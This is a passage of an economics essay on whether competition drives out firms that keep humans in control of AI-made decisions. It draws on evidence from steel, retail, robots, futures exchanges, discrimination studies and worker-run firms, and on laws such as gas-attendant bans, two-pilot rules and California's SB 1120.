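This ordinary turnover could reduce human control much faster than a cost disadvantage would, depending on how many new firms are automated. Suppose 8.3% of both human-controlled and automated firms close each year, and every firm that replaces them is automated. Human-controlled firms would fall from half of all firms to a tenth in about 19 years, even if human control cost nothing. At the lower closure rate of the eleven-product sample, this would take about 37 years. Their share of sales would probably fall more slowly, because plants with weak demand are more likely to close. If new firms were as likely as old ones to keep human control, turnover alone would not reduce it.

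Changes inside firms that stay open have contributed more to productivity growth than turnover has. Among the makers of the eleven products, productivity grew by 5.1% over an average five-year period. Improvements inside surviving plants contributed 3.4 to 4.0 percentage points of that, while the replacement of closing plants by new ones contributed about 1.35. Dosi and colleagues also found that changes inside firms mattered more than shifts in market share, which fits Backus's results for concrete. If automated approval spreads the way other productivity improvements do, most of the human control that disappears will disappear at firms that stay open.

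## What happened to laggards when technology cut costs sharply

Ordinary differences between factories may be a poor guide to what happens when a new technology gives some firms a large and lasting advantage. A laggard, a firm that hasn't adopted a cost-saving technology its rivals use, can close, adopt it too, or carry on with fewer customers. US retailers and steelmakers, manufacturers in France and Spain, a London futures exchange and the telephone company AT&T all faced such a technology. The old way of working lost most of its market within a year in one of these cases and lasted for most of a century in another.

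### Stores and steel plants that could not convert

Among US retailers in the 1990s, the laggards mostly closed. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* that virtually all of the growth in retail labor productivity came from new stores replacing much less productive ones. Many of the stores that closed were single-shop businesses, and many of the new ones belonged to national chains. A shop owner could buy the same cash registers as a chain, but probably couldn't match its warehouses or its bargaining power with suppliers. Among US makers of bread, boxes and similar goods, by contrast, most of the productivity growth came from improvements inside surviving plants.

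The gap in labor productivity may exaggerate the gap in costs, because labor productivity leaves out spending on buildings and equipment. Counting stores can also make adaptation look like failure. A chain that replaces three small stores with one large one has adapted, but the data show three closures and one opening.

Steelmakers went through a slower version of this. A traditional integrated plant makes iron from ore in a blast furnace and turns it into steel. A minimill melts scrap in an electric furnace and can be much smaller. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), in *Reallocation and Technology*, followed US steel plants from 1963 to 2002 and estimated that minimills were 7.5% more productive on average, after correcting for differences in prices and the closure of weak plants. A simpler method gave only about 2%. Minimills also did better than integrated plants owned by the same company,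 so better-run owners don't fully explain the advantage.

Minimills' 7.5% productivity advantage was small compared with the other productivity differences between steel plants, which had a standard deviation of about 30%. If productivity follows a bell curve, a random integrated plant would be more productive than a random minimill about 43% of the time. Yet minimills grew from a very small share of the market to about half by 2002.

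Owners could not convert integrated plants into minimills, so the old technology could decline only as plants shrank or closed. About 23% of the integrated plants that operated in 1963 were still open in 2002, a closure rate of just under 4% a year, which is less than half the usual rate for US factories. Blast furnaces are expensive to build, but once an owner has paid for one, it makes sense to keep it running as long as the price of steel covers wages and materials. Investors even opened 34 new integrated plants between 1963 and 1992. The new technology did not guarantee survival either, since 43 minimills closed between 1983 and 2002, compared with 45 integrated plants.

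What a plant made had a large effect on its chances of survival. Minimills at first made mainly lower-quality products such as bars. Their share of hot-rolled bar rose from 24% in 1977 to 40% in 1982 and 81% in 2002. In sheet steel, which needs higher quality, they still had only about 15% in 1997. An integrated plant that made only sheet in 1963 was about 31 percentage points more likely to survive until 2002 than one that made only bars. This estimate comes from just 78 plants and falls to 22 points when adjusted for plant size and productivity. Plants rarely changed what they made, so the sheet producers' advantage resembles the luck of Alchian's travelers who happened to be on the road with gas stations.

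By 2002 the remaining integrated plants were, on average, as productive as the minimills. Their productivity as a group had risen by about 24%, which Collard-Wexler and De Loecker divide as follows:

| Source of growth among integrated plants | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Improvement inside plants | 9.3 |
| Output moving to better integrated plants | 11.3 |
| New plants replacing closed ones | 3.8 |

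More than 60% of the growth came from selection. The iron ore mines that faced Brazilian competition in the 1980s instead improved mainly by changing their work practices, which a mine can do without replacing its main equipment.

About 9% of steel firms owned both blast furnaces and minimills, and these firms produced 43% of the industry's output. Such a firm could adapt by closing a blast furnace and expanding its minimills, so the plant figures probably overstate how many firms failed.

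The figures for bars give a rough estimate of selection strength after a major change in technology. In the replicator equation, the observed shift and a productivity gap of 7.5% imply a λ of about 1.4 per year, compared with 0.075 to 0.40 for ordinary differences between factories. But integrated plants also paid almost 20% more for their inputs in 1982, so the true cost gap was probably larger, at least for some years. If it averaged 15%, λ was about 0.7. At these two values of λ, supervised firms with a control cost of 5% would take 31 to 63 years to fall from half the market to a tenth.

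### Manufacturers whose rivals bought robots

Manufacturers without robots have mostly stayed in business at a smaller size. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 bought robots in that period, but these were mostly large firms that together employed 20% of the industry's workers. Compared with similar firms, adopters increased value added by about 20% and total hours of work by 11%. Value added per hour rose by nearly 10%, but a broader measure of productivity that also counts capital rose by only 2.4%, so the cost advantage may have been modest.

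Acemoglu and colleagues estimated how robot adoption affected adopters' rivals by comparing firms in the same main industry that differed in how much they sold in other industries where robots were common. A firm's employment fell by 2.5% when competitors making another 10% of the sales in its markets adopted robots. That estimate gives large firms more weight, and the loss is about 1% if all firms are weighted equally. Adopters' gains raised total manufacturing employment by 0.7%, while rivals' losses lowered it by 3.9%.

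Competitors' robots had no detectable effect on the share of a firm's value added that went to its workers. Firms that didn't adopt robots seem to have lost business and not found another way to use less labor. However, the study includes only firms active for the whole period, so it can't measure how many closed.

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) covered a longer period, 1990 to 2016, using an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers. Adopting robots raised a firm's output by 20% to 25% within four years and its employment by about 10%. Labor costs fell by five to seven percentage points as a share of the firm's production value. If robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half, firms without robots lost about 10% of their jobs. These firms also became significantly more likely to close as robots spread, so some of the adjustment came through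 closures.

In one group of fewer than 100 firms that stayed in the survey for all 27 years, those that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their workforces by more than 50% over the next 18 years, while those that never did cut theirs by more than 20%. Koch and colleagues found that adopters tended to be larger and more productive before they bought any robots, so some of the difference in growth would probably have appeared without the robots.

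VoxEU's *robots and firms*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, attributed about a third of the productivity gains from robots to workers moving from firms without robots to firms with them, and the rest to improvements at the firms that adopted robots. I put little weight on this split, because the 2020 version of the study found only small effects of robots on productivity, and only among exporters.

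### How London lost the Bund

The fastest case involved two exchanges that offered almost the same bond future, which is an agreement to buy or sell a bond at a set price on a later date. In the mid-1990s, most trading in futures on the Bund, the ten-year German government bond, took place at LIFFE in London, where traders stood in pits and made deals by shouting and using hand signals. The Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) in Frankfurt also offered Bund futures, but its traders entered orders on screens and a computer matched them.

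LIFFE's share of the trading fell from 75% to 10% in the twelve months to June 1998, according to The Independent. Euromoney's *chicago exchanges stand tall once more* dates Frankfurt's final victory to the start of 1998, so much of the business had probably moved by then. At the same pace, a product's market share would fall from half to a tenth in eight months.

The ordinary replicator equation can't plausibly explain this shift. The ratio of London's trading to Frankfurt's fell from 3:1 to 1:9, so λ multiplied by the cost gap must have been about 3.3. Even with a λ of 5, the floor's costs would have had to exceed the screen's by 66% of the price. But DTB could reach new customers by putting a screen in a bank's office, without first saving up its profits to build a factory for each new group. A trader in a London pit had to be there in person.

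Traders also had a reason to move together. Someone selling 500 contracts is more likely to find buyers where most of the trading happens. A busy exchange therefore usually has a smaller spread, the difference between the prices at which people can buy and sell. For a large trader, a slightly wider spread can easily cost more than lower fees save.

A simple model shows how this can produce a sudden collapse. Let x be London's share of trading, and let k measure how much a lack of other traders adds to the cost of a trade. Let f_L and f_F be the costs that don't depend on where others trade, such as fees and the pay of staff on the floor. The costs of one trade in London and Frankfurt are:

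C_L = f_L + k(1 − x)

C_F = f_F + kx

London is cheaper only if its share is above a tipping point:

x > 1/2 + (f_L − f_F)/(2k)

Suppose k is $20 and London's fees and staff cost $6 more per trade than Frankfurt's. The tipping point is then 65%, so London is safe with 75% of the trading. Every trader might prefer the screen if the others moved too, but nobody wants to go first. If the cost difference grows to $12, perhaps because Frankfurt cuts its fees, the tipping point rises to 80% and London's 75% is no longer enough.

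| London's share of trading | Extra cost of a trade in London, $6 difference | Extra cost of a trade in London, $12 difference |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | −$4 | $2 |
| 50% | $6 | $12 |
| 10% | $22 | $28 |

At first, leaving London saves a trader only $2. But each departure makes London a worse place to trade for those who remain, and once its share falls to 10%, staying costs them $28 per trade. These numbers are invented, and the actual gap between the exchanges' fees may have been larger or smaller. The model's main lesson is that a costly practice can look secure for years and then collapse after a small change in costs.

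The same effect made it hard for London to win the trading back. FOW's *NYSE Liffe challenges Eurex with German govt bond futures* describes a new attempt 15 years later, when LIFFE had to compete with "super-liquid" contracts at Eurex, DTB's successor.

LIFFE survived because it gave up its trading floor. It moved what was left of its Bund trading to screens in 1998 and its other contracts over the next few years. Its electronic system, LIFFE Connect, became good enough to sell, and the Chicago Board of Trade, formerly Eurex's partner in electronic trading, chose to use it from January 2004. London lost its main German contract through market selection, but floor trading at LIFFE ended because the exchange imitated its electronic competitor.

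### AT&T and its operators

AT&T began to automate call switching only in the late 1910s, although inventors had developed labor-saving mechanical switching in the 1880s (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). Operators had at one time made up more than half of the company's workforce. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T put mechanical switching into over half of the US telephone network (Feigenbaum and Gross, *Answering the Call of Automation*). The whole process took nearly a century.

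Weak competition must have helped, but it doesn't fully explain the delay, since a monopolist also gains from cutting its costs.

Feigenbaum and Gross emphasize that call switching was connected to nearly everything else AT&T did. The company had built a complicated system around its operators, and it could automate only after it had adapted the new technology and its own organization to each other. For example, Price (2019) explains in *Goodbye, Operator* that callers had always told an operator whom they wanted to reach. Replacing her therefore took more than a machine that could connect two wires as well as she did. It also required telephones with dials and customers who knew how to use them.

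Claims handlers may have similar connections to the rest of an insurer. A handler who approves payouts may also calm angry customers, notice that one repair shop sends suspicious bills, and explain refusals when someone complains. If the insurer automates only her approvals, these other tasks might no longer get done. That could delay automation even where the AI makes better payout decisions than she does.

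### Why some laggards fell behind so quickly

For three of these cases, we can calculate how long the old technology would take to fall from 50% to 10% of the market at the observed pace.

| Old technology | Observed change | Years observed | Years from half the market to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor trading of Bund futures | Share fell from 75% to 10% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Hot-rolled bar from integrated plants | Share fell from 76% to 19% | 25 | 21 |
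| Spanish manufacturing without robots | Jobs per firm fell by 47% relative to adopters | 18 | 63 |

The Spanish row assumes that sales moved in line with jobs. Robot users need fewer workers for the same output, so sales probably moved faster.

The availability of close substitutes explains these differences better than the size of the cost gap. Integrated steel plants were only moderately less productive than minimills, but they lost most of the bar market because customers could buy nearly identical bars from a minimill. The same plants kept their customers for decades in products for which minimills couldn't make a good substitute, such as most sheet steel. Bund traders could also get almost the same contract elsewhere, and each one who left gave the others another reason to leave.

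How quickly newcomers could expand also mattered. Minimill companies and retail chains had to build each new mill or store, whereas an electronic exchange could take over most of a market with little construction. Insurers fall in between because they can expand their software quickly but not their capital.

Home insurance customers also gain little from having the same insurer as everyone else, whereas the Bund's move was so sudden because traders gain from using the same exchange. Customers usually reconsider their policies once a year, if at all. The supervised insurer therefore seems unlikely to collapse within a year, unless a few large brokers or lenders choose policies for most of its customers. A business that runs a marketplace could be in more danger, because buyers and sellers might well leave together if human checks slowed trading on an exchange or a freight platform.

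Laggards were most likely to close when they couldn't copy their lower-cost competitors. A steel plant couldn't convert, and a single shop couldn't become a national chain. LIFFE survived by switching to electronic trading, though its trading floor closed. AT&T could convert too, but it had to change much of its business. In its ability to copy competitors, an insurer is more like LIFFE and AT&T than like a steel plant.

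Most of these technologies replaced human labor but left people with authority over decisions. US steelmakers cut their workforce from about 500,000 to 100,000 between 1960 and 2000, but managers still decided what to produce. Telephone operators had connected the calls that customers asked for, so automating their work left customers in control of whom to call. When Bund trading moved to Frankfurt, a computer took over matching orders, while people still chose what to buy and at what price. Retail comes closest to an exception, since many shop owners who had decided what to stock went out of business, but their decisions passed to human managers at the chains.

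Removing a person's final approval usually saves much less than replacing four-fifths of a workforce, so selection against firms that keep the approval should be slower than these cases suggest. But the change can also be much easier for other firms to copy, at least where nothing else at the insurer depends on the handler's approval.

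## Whether firms that pay for a preference are driven out

An insurer can stop paying people to approve claims at any time, whereas an integrated steel plant couldn't become a minimill. If the insurer keeps these workers even though they cost more than they save, its owners are paying for something they value. Economists have long studied another costly preference, that of employers who would rather not hire women or black workers. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the economist Gary Becker argued that competition erodes this preference because employers who act on it give up profit.

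### Becker's prediction

Suppose men and women do a job equally well, but men earn 100 and women earn 90. Becker measured an employer's prejudice by the amount, d, that he mentally adds to a woman's wage. An employer with a d of 15 acts as if a woman cost 105, so he hires a man for 100. An employer with a d of 5 hires the woman. If a man's wage is half the price of what he produces, hiring him instead of a woman adds 5% of that price to the employer's costs. Selection then works against that employer as it would against an insurer with a 5% control cost. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1973 that only the least discriminatory firms survive in the long run.

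Whether a firm that pays for a preference is driven out depends on its rivals. Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (1998), in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination*, complain that people who cite Becker often gloss over his conditions for competition to eliminate prejudice. In a fully competitive market, there must be enough potential employers without the prejudice. Where entry is possible but competition is imperfect, one such employer can be enough, provided its unit costs don't rise as it grows. If nobody can enter, unprejudiced buyers may still eliminate prejudice by taking over the firms.

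Becker made an exception to the takeover argument for nepotism, his term for employers enjoying favoring one group, as opposed to disliking another. The distinction matters for human control. In the earlier market power example, the insurer was worth 120 per policy with human control and 200 without it. An owner who only dislikes being associated with automated decisions can sell for 200 and end the association. But an owner who enjoys running an insurer where people decide would lose that enjoyment by selling. If it is worth 10 per policy to her each year, she values the company at 220 per policy and refuses the offer of 200.

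Competition for customers can still force an owner to give up human control. If rivals push the price below her costs, she can keep paying for human control only as long as her money lasts.

### When competition increased

Until the 1970s, most US states limited where banks could open branches. They lifted these limits at different times over the next 25 years. *The Division of Spoils* (Black and Strahan, 2001) uses these differences in timing to study how competition affected wages, comparing bank employees with other workers in states that had and had not deregulated. After deregulation, men's wages in banking fell by about 12% and women's by only 3%. *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black, 1999) reports that women's share of managerial jobs rose by about four percentage points.

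Banks apparently spent part of their protected profits on favoring men, and stopped when those profits shrank. Men may also have held more of the jobs whose pay depended on protected profits, so their wages could have fallen further than women's even without prejudice. However, some of women's relative gain came within occupations, so differences between jobs can't easily explain all of it. The data come from a survey of workers, not banks, so they don't show whether prejudiced banks closed, lost business or changed their practices.

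Black also describes her work with Elizabeth Brainerd on foreign trade. They found that between 1977 and 1994, imports narrowed the unexplained wage gap between men and women more in industries with a few dominant firms than in those that were already competitive. This too is evidence about wages, and firms could have produced the whole effect by changing how they paid people, without any being driven out.

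### Whether prejudiced firms grow more slowly

Hellerstein and colleagues matched workers' census answers to 3,089 US manufacturing plants to test whether plants with a larger share of women were more profitable. Among the quarter of plants with the largest shares of their industries' output, a workforce ten percentage points more female was associated with a profit rate 1.6 points higher. They found no clear relationship at the other plants. Becker's theory predicts this pattern if only firms with market power can afford to be prejudiced.

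The share of women is an indirect measure of prejudice, since plants with different machinery may need different workers. But the result became stronger when the economists compared plants within narrower industries, where technology should be more alike.

They then followed the leading plants from 1990 to 1995. Plants with fewer women did not grow significantly more slowly and were not significantly more likely to change owners. According to the published abstract, the market did not punish discriminatory employers in either way.

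That conclusion needs qualifying because the test could have detected only fairly strong selection. Within narrow industries, the estimated effect of a ten-point higher share of women on five-year sales growth was close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.6 to +3.9 percentage points. If we treat the 1.6-point difference in profit as a cost gap, the census estimate of 0.19 for selection strength, λ, implies a growth difference of only 1.5 points over five years, which is well within that interval. The study is therefore evidence against a λ above about 0.5, but we can't use it to distinguish slow selection from none.

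### Whether they close sooner

Weber and Zulehner (2010), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, followed 29,935 Austrian start-ups that opened between 1978 and 2003. They measured each firm's share of women about a year after it opened, relative to the average for its industry. Firms in the lowest quarter closed about 18 months sooner than firms with a typical share. The median survival time was 6.25 years. Firms with an unusually high share of women lasted no longer than typical ones.

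A start-up with five employees can have few women by chance, so if prejudice explains the result, the link should be stronger among larger firms, and it was. Weber and Zulehner also used changes in the local supply of female workers to check whether hidden differences between firms explained the link. These estimates had the same sign but were much less precise. The records contain no profits, prices or working hours, and as far as the researchers could tell, 74% of the firms had not closed when observation ended. Weber and Zulehner acknowledge that a low share of women might be one sign of generally bad management.

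Prejudiced firms that survived tended to hire more women over their first five years. An insurer that starts out keeping humans in control on principle could likewise survive by giving up that principle.

Weber and Zulehner's model also explains how a costly preference can last even though the firms that hold it close sooner. New founders with the same preference keep arriving. Suppose a fraction a of new firms keep people in charge. A fraction h of those firms close each year, compared with a fraction k of the others. If the number of new firms is steady, the long-run share of firms with human control is

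(a/h) / [a/h + (1 − a)/k]

If a is 20%, h is 12% and k is 10%, the share settles at about 17%. That difference in closure rates is close to the Austrian estimate, but it lowers the share by only three percentage points. The share would depend much more on what founders want and what investors will fund.

The most direct measure of prejudice comes from New York, where researchers in 2004 sent teams of young men with equivalent résumés to apply for jobs at 170 businesses. Each team had a black, a white and a Latino applicant. Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, later found 139 of these employers in a business database. Of the 33 that had discriminated against the black applicant, 36% had closed by 2010, compared with 17% of the other 106.

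These percentages represent 12 and 18 closures. If four of the 12 businesses had stayed open, the rates would have been 24% and 17%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 61% of the businesses were in retail, and the period included the 2008 financial crisis. One set of applications is also a noisy measure of an employer's prejudice.

The difference, a yearly closure rate of about 7% instead of 3%, seems too large for the cost of discrimination alone to explain. Among US factories, a 10% productivity disadvantage raises the yearly risk of closing by only about half a percentage point, so a discriminating employer would need a disadvantage of roughly 80% to account for the difference. As another explanation, Pager suggests that employers who hire on a "gut feeling" may also make poor decisions about money and investment. Firms that keep human control may have no such weakness,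 so the New York result is a poor basis for predicting how often they will close.

### Firms that their workers control

Worker-managed firms are a closer comparison to human control than firms that discriminate, because they have a costly rule about who makes decisions, while discrimination is a preference about whom to hire. In Uruguay, each member of a worker-managed firm has one vote in electing a council, which usually appoints the managers.

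Economists have given several reasons to expect these firms to fail. Members who will soon leave have little reason to invest for profits they won't receive. Lenders may worry that members will raise their own pay instead of repaying a loan. And workers may disagree about wages, effort and job security, while outside shareholders can more easily agree on profit.

Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, tested this with Uruguayan social security records from 1997 to 2009. His sample had 29,125 new firms, 223 of them worker-managed. After leaving out firms with fewer than six workers and adjusting for payroll taxes, he found that a worker-managed firm's risk of closing at any given age was 29% lower than a conventional firm's.

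The advantage came from services, where the risk was 46% lower. He found no significant difference in manufacturing or transport. Service firms need less equipment, so difficulty in raising capital should hurt them less. Insurers are also service firms, but they need a lot of capital, so the average for services may be too optimistic for them.

Only 90 of the worker-managed firms closed, so there are few cases to compare within a sector. These firms also paid no corporate income tax, though Burdín cites an estimate that this tax averages only about 1% of revenue. A harder problem is that people who found a cooperative may be unusually committed to it. If so, forcing the same rules on other firms might not help them survive.

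A worker-managed firm can also stay open while workers' control fades, if it hires more and more employees who have no vote. Burdín's result held when he excluded firms that averaged more than one non-voting employee for every five members. In most cases, then, workers' control seems to have survived along with the firm.

Among firms that stayed open, conventional ones added jobs faster, so worker-managed firms could have lost market share despite closing less often. Worker-managed firms were also rare from the start, making up less than 1% of the new firms. Burdín concludes that poor survival can't explain why there are so few of them. They are probably rare because they are hard to found and finance, and a company that promises investors it will always keep people in charge might have the same difficulty.

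*What do we know about worker co-operatives?*, a review of the evidence, also finds that worker cooperatives last at least as long as other businesses and have more stable employment. Burdín suggests that this stability may explain why the Uruguayan firms survived better. A rule that looks like a pure cost in theory can have benefits that economists don't expect.

### Worker seats on company boards

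German law gives workers in many companies a weaker kind of power, the right to elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling warned in 1979 that workers with such power would consume the firm's assets and that investors would stop providing capital.

A 1994 reform made it possible to test the warning. Existing stock corporations had to keep their worker representatives, but those founded after August 10 of that year needed none unless they reached 500 employees. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after that date. As a further check, they used limited liability companies, whose rules did not change.

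The study found no effect on wages, and its estimates rule out an increase of more than about 4%. Companies with worker representatives had 40% to 50% larger capital stocks in the long run, the opposite of what Jensen and Meckling predicted. Companies founded within a few years of each other are easier to compare than cooperatives and ordinary firms, so this study provides stronger evidence about cause than the Uruguayan one.

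In Finland, a 1991 law gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, report that the law did not harm productivity or firm survival and may have improved both. Firms also did not keep their workforce just below 150 to avoid the law, as they might have if it had been expensive. A 2025 study of large French firms had similar results. The effect on financial returns is still an open question.

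But shareholders can outvote the workers on these boards, which is one reason Jäger and Schoefer give for the small effects. A claims handler who can comment on the AI's decision but not change it is in a similar position. The German evidence makes it plausible that a firm can afford to consult people, but it gives much less reason to think a firm can afford to give them the final say.

### How far the comparison holds

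Becker's theory fits human control best when owners pay for it purely on principle and automated rivals can expand. It fits less well if human control prevents costly mistakes, because the prejudiced employer in Becker's theory gets no business benefit from what he pays. An insurer that keeps humans in control can also advertise this to customers and investors who share its owners' values. Those investors might accept a return of 4% when an automated insurer offers 6%, and the firm could then survive as long as they stay invested and its premiums cover its other costs.

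The most serious difference is how large the cost could be. According to figures that Weber and Zulehner cite, Austrian women working full-time earned about 22% less than men in 2003–2005. Even if that whole gap were due to prejudice, a firm that spends 60% of its revenue on wages for men could save only about 13% of revenue by hiring women instead. If AI could do the same work for a tenth of the wages, an automated rival would save 54% of revenue.

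An insurer that uses AI for most of the work and pays people only for the final approval faces a much smaller gap, perhaps smaller than the prejudiced employer's. But if people can check an AI's decisions only by redoing much of the work, owners would have to give up far more than the employers in these studies did.

Competition also tends to reduce the cost of prejudice. When unprejudiced employers hire more women, they bid up women's wages, which shrinks their advantage over the remaining prejudiced employers. Automated firms might likewise bid up the price of computing for a while, but suppliers can build more capacity. If AI keeps getting cheaper, the cost of keeping people in charge could keep rising even after most rivals have automated.

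## Laws that require a human

An owner who pays for human control on principle can lose customers to rivals that don't. A law that makes every insurer pay for it removes that disadvantage. In the replicator equation, a firm's market share depends on the gap between the industry's average cost and its own. If a law adds the same cost, h, to every firm, the gap is

(c̄ + h) − (c_i + h) = c̄ − c_i

The h cancels out, so no firm loses market share because of it.

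When the law requires every insurer to hire human reviewers, customers end up paying for them. In the market power example, an automated insurer with costs of 80 could charge 85, which was too little for a supervised insurer with costs of 88. If the automated insurer must also spend 8 on reviewers, both insurers lose money at 85 and have to charge at least 88 or go out of business. Some customers will buy less cover at the higher price, and the industry may shrink, but careful firms won't shrink faster than the rest.

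A law that requires a human also stops managers from dropping human control because they copy a rival or change their minds. Market power and subsidies keep a supervised insurer open, but they don't prevent either of these.

Selection still acts on whatever the law does not specify. Suppose careful review costs 5% of the price, and a rival satisfies the same law for 0.5% by paying someone to approve everything. With λ = 1, the remaining cost gap of 4.5% of the price reduces careful firms from half the market to a tenth in 49 years, compared with 44 years without the law. The law's protection therefore depends on what it requires the human to do.

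### Gas station attendants

In 1949, a small New Jersey gas station was undercutting its larger competitors by letting drivers pump their own gas. To stop it, the competitors petitioned for a law banning self-service, citing safety and jobs, and got one, according to Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026).

The present version of New Jersey's law on pumping gas dates from January 1990, and the New Jersey State Library's *Legislative History Checklist* reproduces its text. Only an attendant may pump gas. She needs at least one full working day of supervised practice, and she must refuse to pump while the engine is running. The duty to refuse gives her real power over one safety decision, though most of her job is manual work that the customer could do.

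The ban's cost can be estimated fairly well from Oregon, which had a similar ban from 1951. At the start of 2018, Oregon let stations in rural counties offer self-service at all hours. In *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices*, Melo (2024) compared prices there with prices in counties where the ban remained. In his summary for the Cato Institute, he reports that the change lowered prices by an average of 4.4 cents a gallon, or about $29 a year for a driver who uses 656 gallons, the US average in 2015.

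New Jersey's wage bill gives a similar figure. If the state's roughly 7,000 attendants all worked full-time at $16 an hour, their wages would total about $230 million a year, or around 6 cents for each of the roughly 4 billion gallons sold there.

The same rule costs some stations far more than others, because an attendant has to be there even when few customers come:

| Gallons sold per hour of an attendant's time | Wage cost per gallon at $16 an hour |
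|---|---|
| 50 | 32 cents |
| 200 | 8 cents |
| 400 | 4 cents |

Oregon's legislature first loosened the ban where this problem was worst. A 2015 law allowed self-service at night in counties with fewer than 40,000 people, and a 2017 law removed the limit on hours for small counties in eastern Oregon (Reiley 2023, *HB 2426 A Staff Measure Summary*).

The ban had other gaps. Jefferson Public Radio (2023) reported that drivers of diesel vehicles and customers with cards for commercial stations could always serve themselves, and that only the state's fire marshals, fewer than three dozen people, could enforce the rule. These gaps seem to have done little to weaken the ban, probably because few drivers would switch to diesel just to pump their own fuel.

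A shortage of workers did more to bring about repeal. Portland Monthly's *Oil Crisis* (2024) reports that Oregon stations had 200 vacancies for attendants in 2017 and 596 in 2022, and that employers called 93% of the 2022 vacancies difficult to fill. Fuel companies had lobbied for repeal for years. The shortage allowed a grocers' association to argue that repeal would eliminate no jobs, because half the pumps at most stations were already closed for lack of staff (claim reported by Boing Boing, 2023). The governor signed the repeal on August 4, 2023, effective immediately.

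Oregon still requires some attendants. In 16 counties, which include Portland and most other large cities, a station can offer self-service at no more than half its pumps, and only while an attendant is available. It must also charge the same price at both kinds of pump. The State of Oregon lists these rules as current. The same-price rule keeps customers from choosing self-service to save money. Because an attendant must be available, a station can't dismiss its last one, so the 2023 law probably saves less per gallon than the rural one did. That may be why prices showed no clear change afterward.

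New Jersey's ban is still in force. In *More Buc-ee’s opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason* (July 2026), Deminski blamed the ban for keeping Buc-ee’s, a Texas chain of giant travel stops, out of the state. If he is right, the law protects existing stations from new competitors as well as from each other. A repeal bill introduced on January 13, 2026 went to a Senate committee and had moved no further by May.

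### Two pilots in the cockpit

US airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight, one of them in command. In Europe, the rule covers commercial flights on all jets and on any other airplane with more than nine passenger seats. The second pilot has much more influence than a gas station attendant, because she checks the other pilot's decisions, notices if he falls ill, and can take over the controls.

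Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault applied to European regulators for permission to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. The pilot flying would be alone for two hours or more at a time. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), using interviews, a survey and flight simulator experiments.

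In one simulated emergency, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot came back. Earlier research found that a pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated, and the sensors that Rutten and colleagues reviewed did this less reliably than a person. A pilot may also think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, she has 15 to 30 seconds to put on a mask.

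EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot during cruise is as safe as two. It had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). For now, its rules will focus on new cockpit technology for two-pilot crews.

This puts the burden of proof on companies that want to remove a person, but the protection isn't permanent. EASA wants any future case for smaller crews to rest on data from normal two-pilot flights, so second pilots may spend years helping to test the system that replaces them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA was also moving toward specific requirements for AI in the cockpit.

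The savings from smaller crews are also uncertain. An earlier EASA paper named lower operating costs as one reason to consider them. But Rutten and colleagues expected most of an airline's costs to stay the same unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts, and the airline would have to pay for new equipment and training. If they are right, airlines have less reason to oppose the two-pilot rule than its defenders fear.

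Private and charter flying is the main exempt substitute. US charter operators generally need a second pilot only on aircraft with ten or more passenger seats. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also let pilots with special training fly some Cessna Citation jets alone, although the manufacturer had certified the jets for two. That exemption lasted 40 years and affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The FAA ended it in September 2026 after finding "widespread noncompliance" with the conditions (Godlewski 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Within a month, the agency's head voiced support for finding another way to allow single-pilot flights (Daleo 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

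These exemptions hardly threaten the airlines' second pilot, because a seat on a small jet costs far more than one on an airliner. Foreign competition could be a greater threat. If Europe allowed one pilot during cruise and the United States did not, US airlines could face rivals with smaller crews on transatlantic routes and would then have a reason to ask for the same permission, even if they had been content with the old rule.

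Unions are trying to prevent this by campaigning in many countries at once. In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck. It was acting on a 2024 resolution by unions with nearly 16.5 million members (ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*).

### A clinician for every refusal

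California's SB 1120, signed in September 2024 and in effect since January 1, 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI to judge whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, not the AI, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. The rule still applies if an insurer hires a contractor to run the AI.

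On paper, this is human control in the strict sense because the clinician makes the decision. But insurers can let software approve requests alone, so the clinician guards only against wrongful denials.

Requiring a clinician to review refusals gives an insurer a reason to refuse less often. Suppose its AI judges a $100 test unnecessary, and clinicians agree with such judgments 70% of the time. Sending the request to a clinician saves the insurer $70 on average, before the cost of the review. If the review costs $80, the insurer loses less money by approving the test. Patients benefit when the AI is wrong, but they also pay for unnecessary tests through their premiums.

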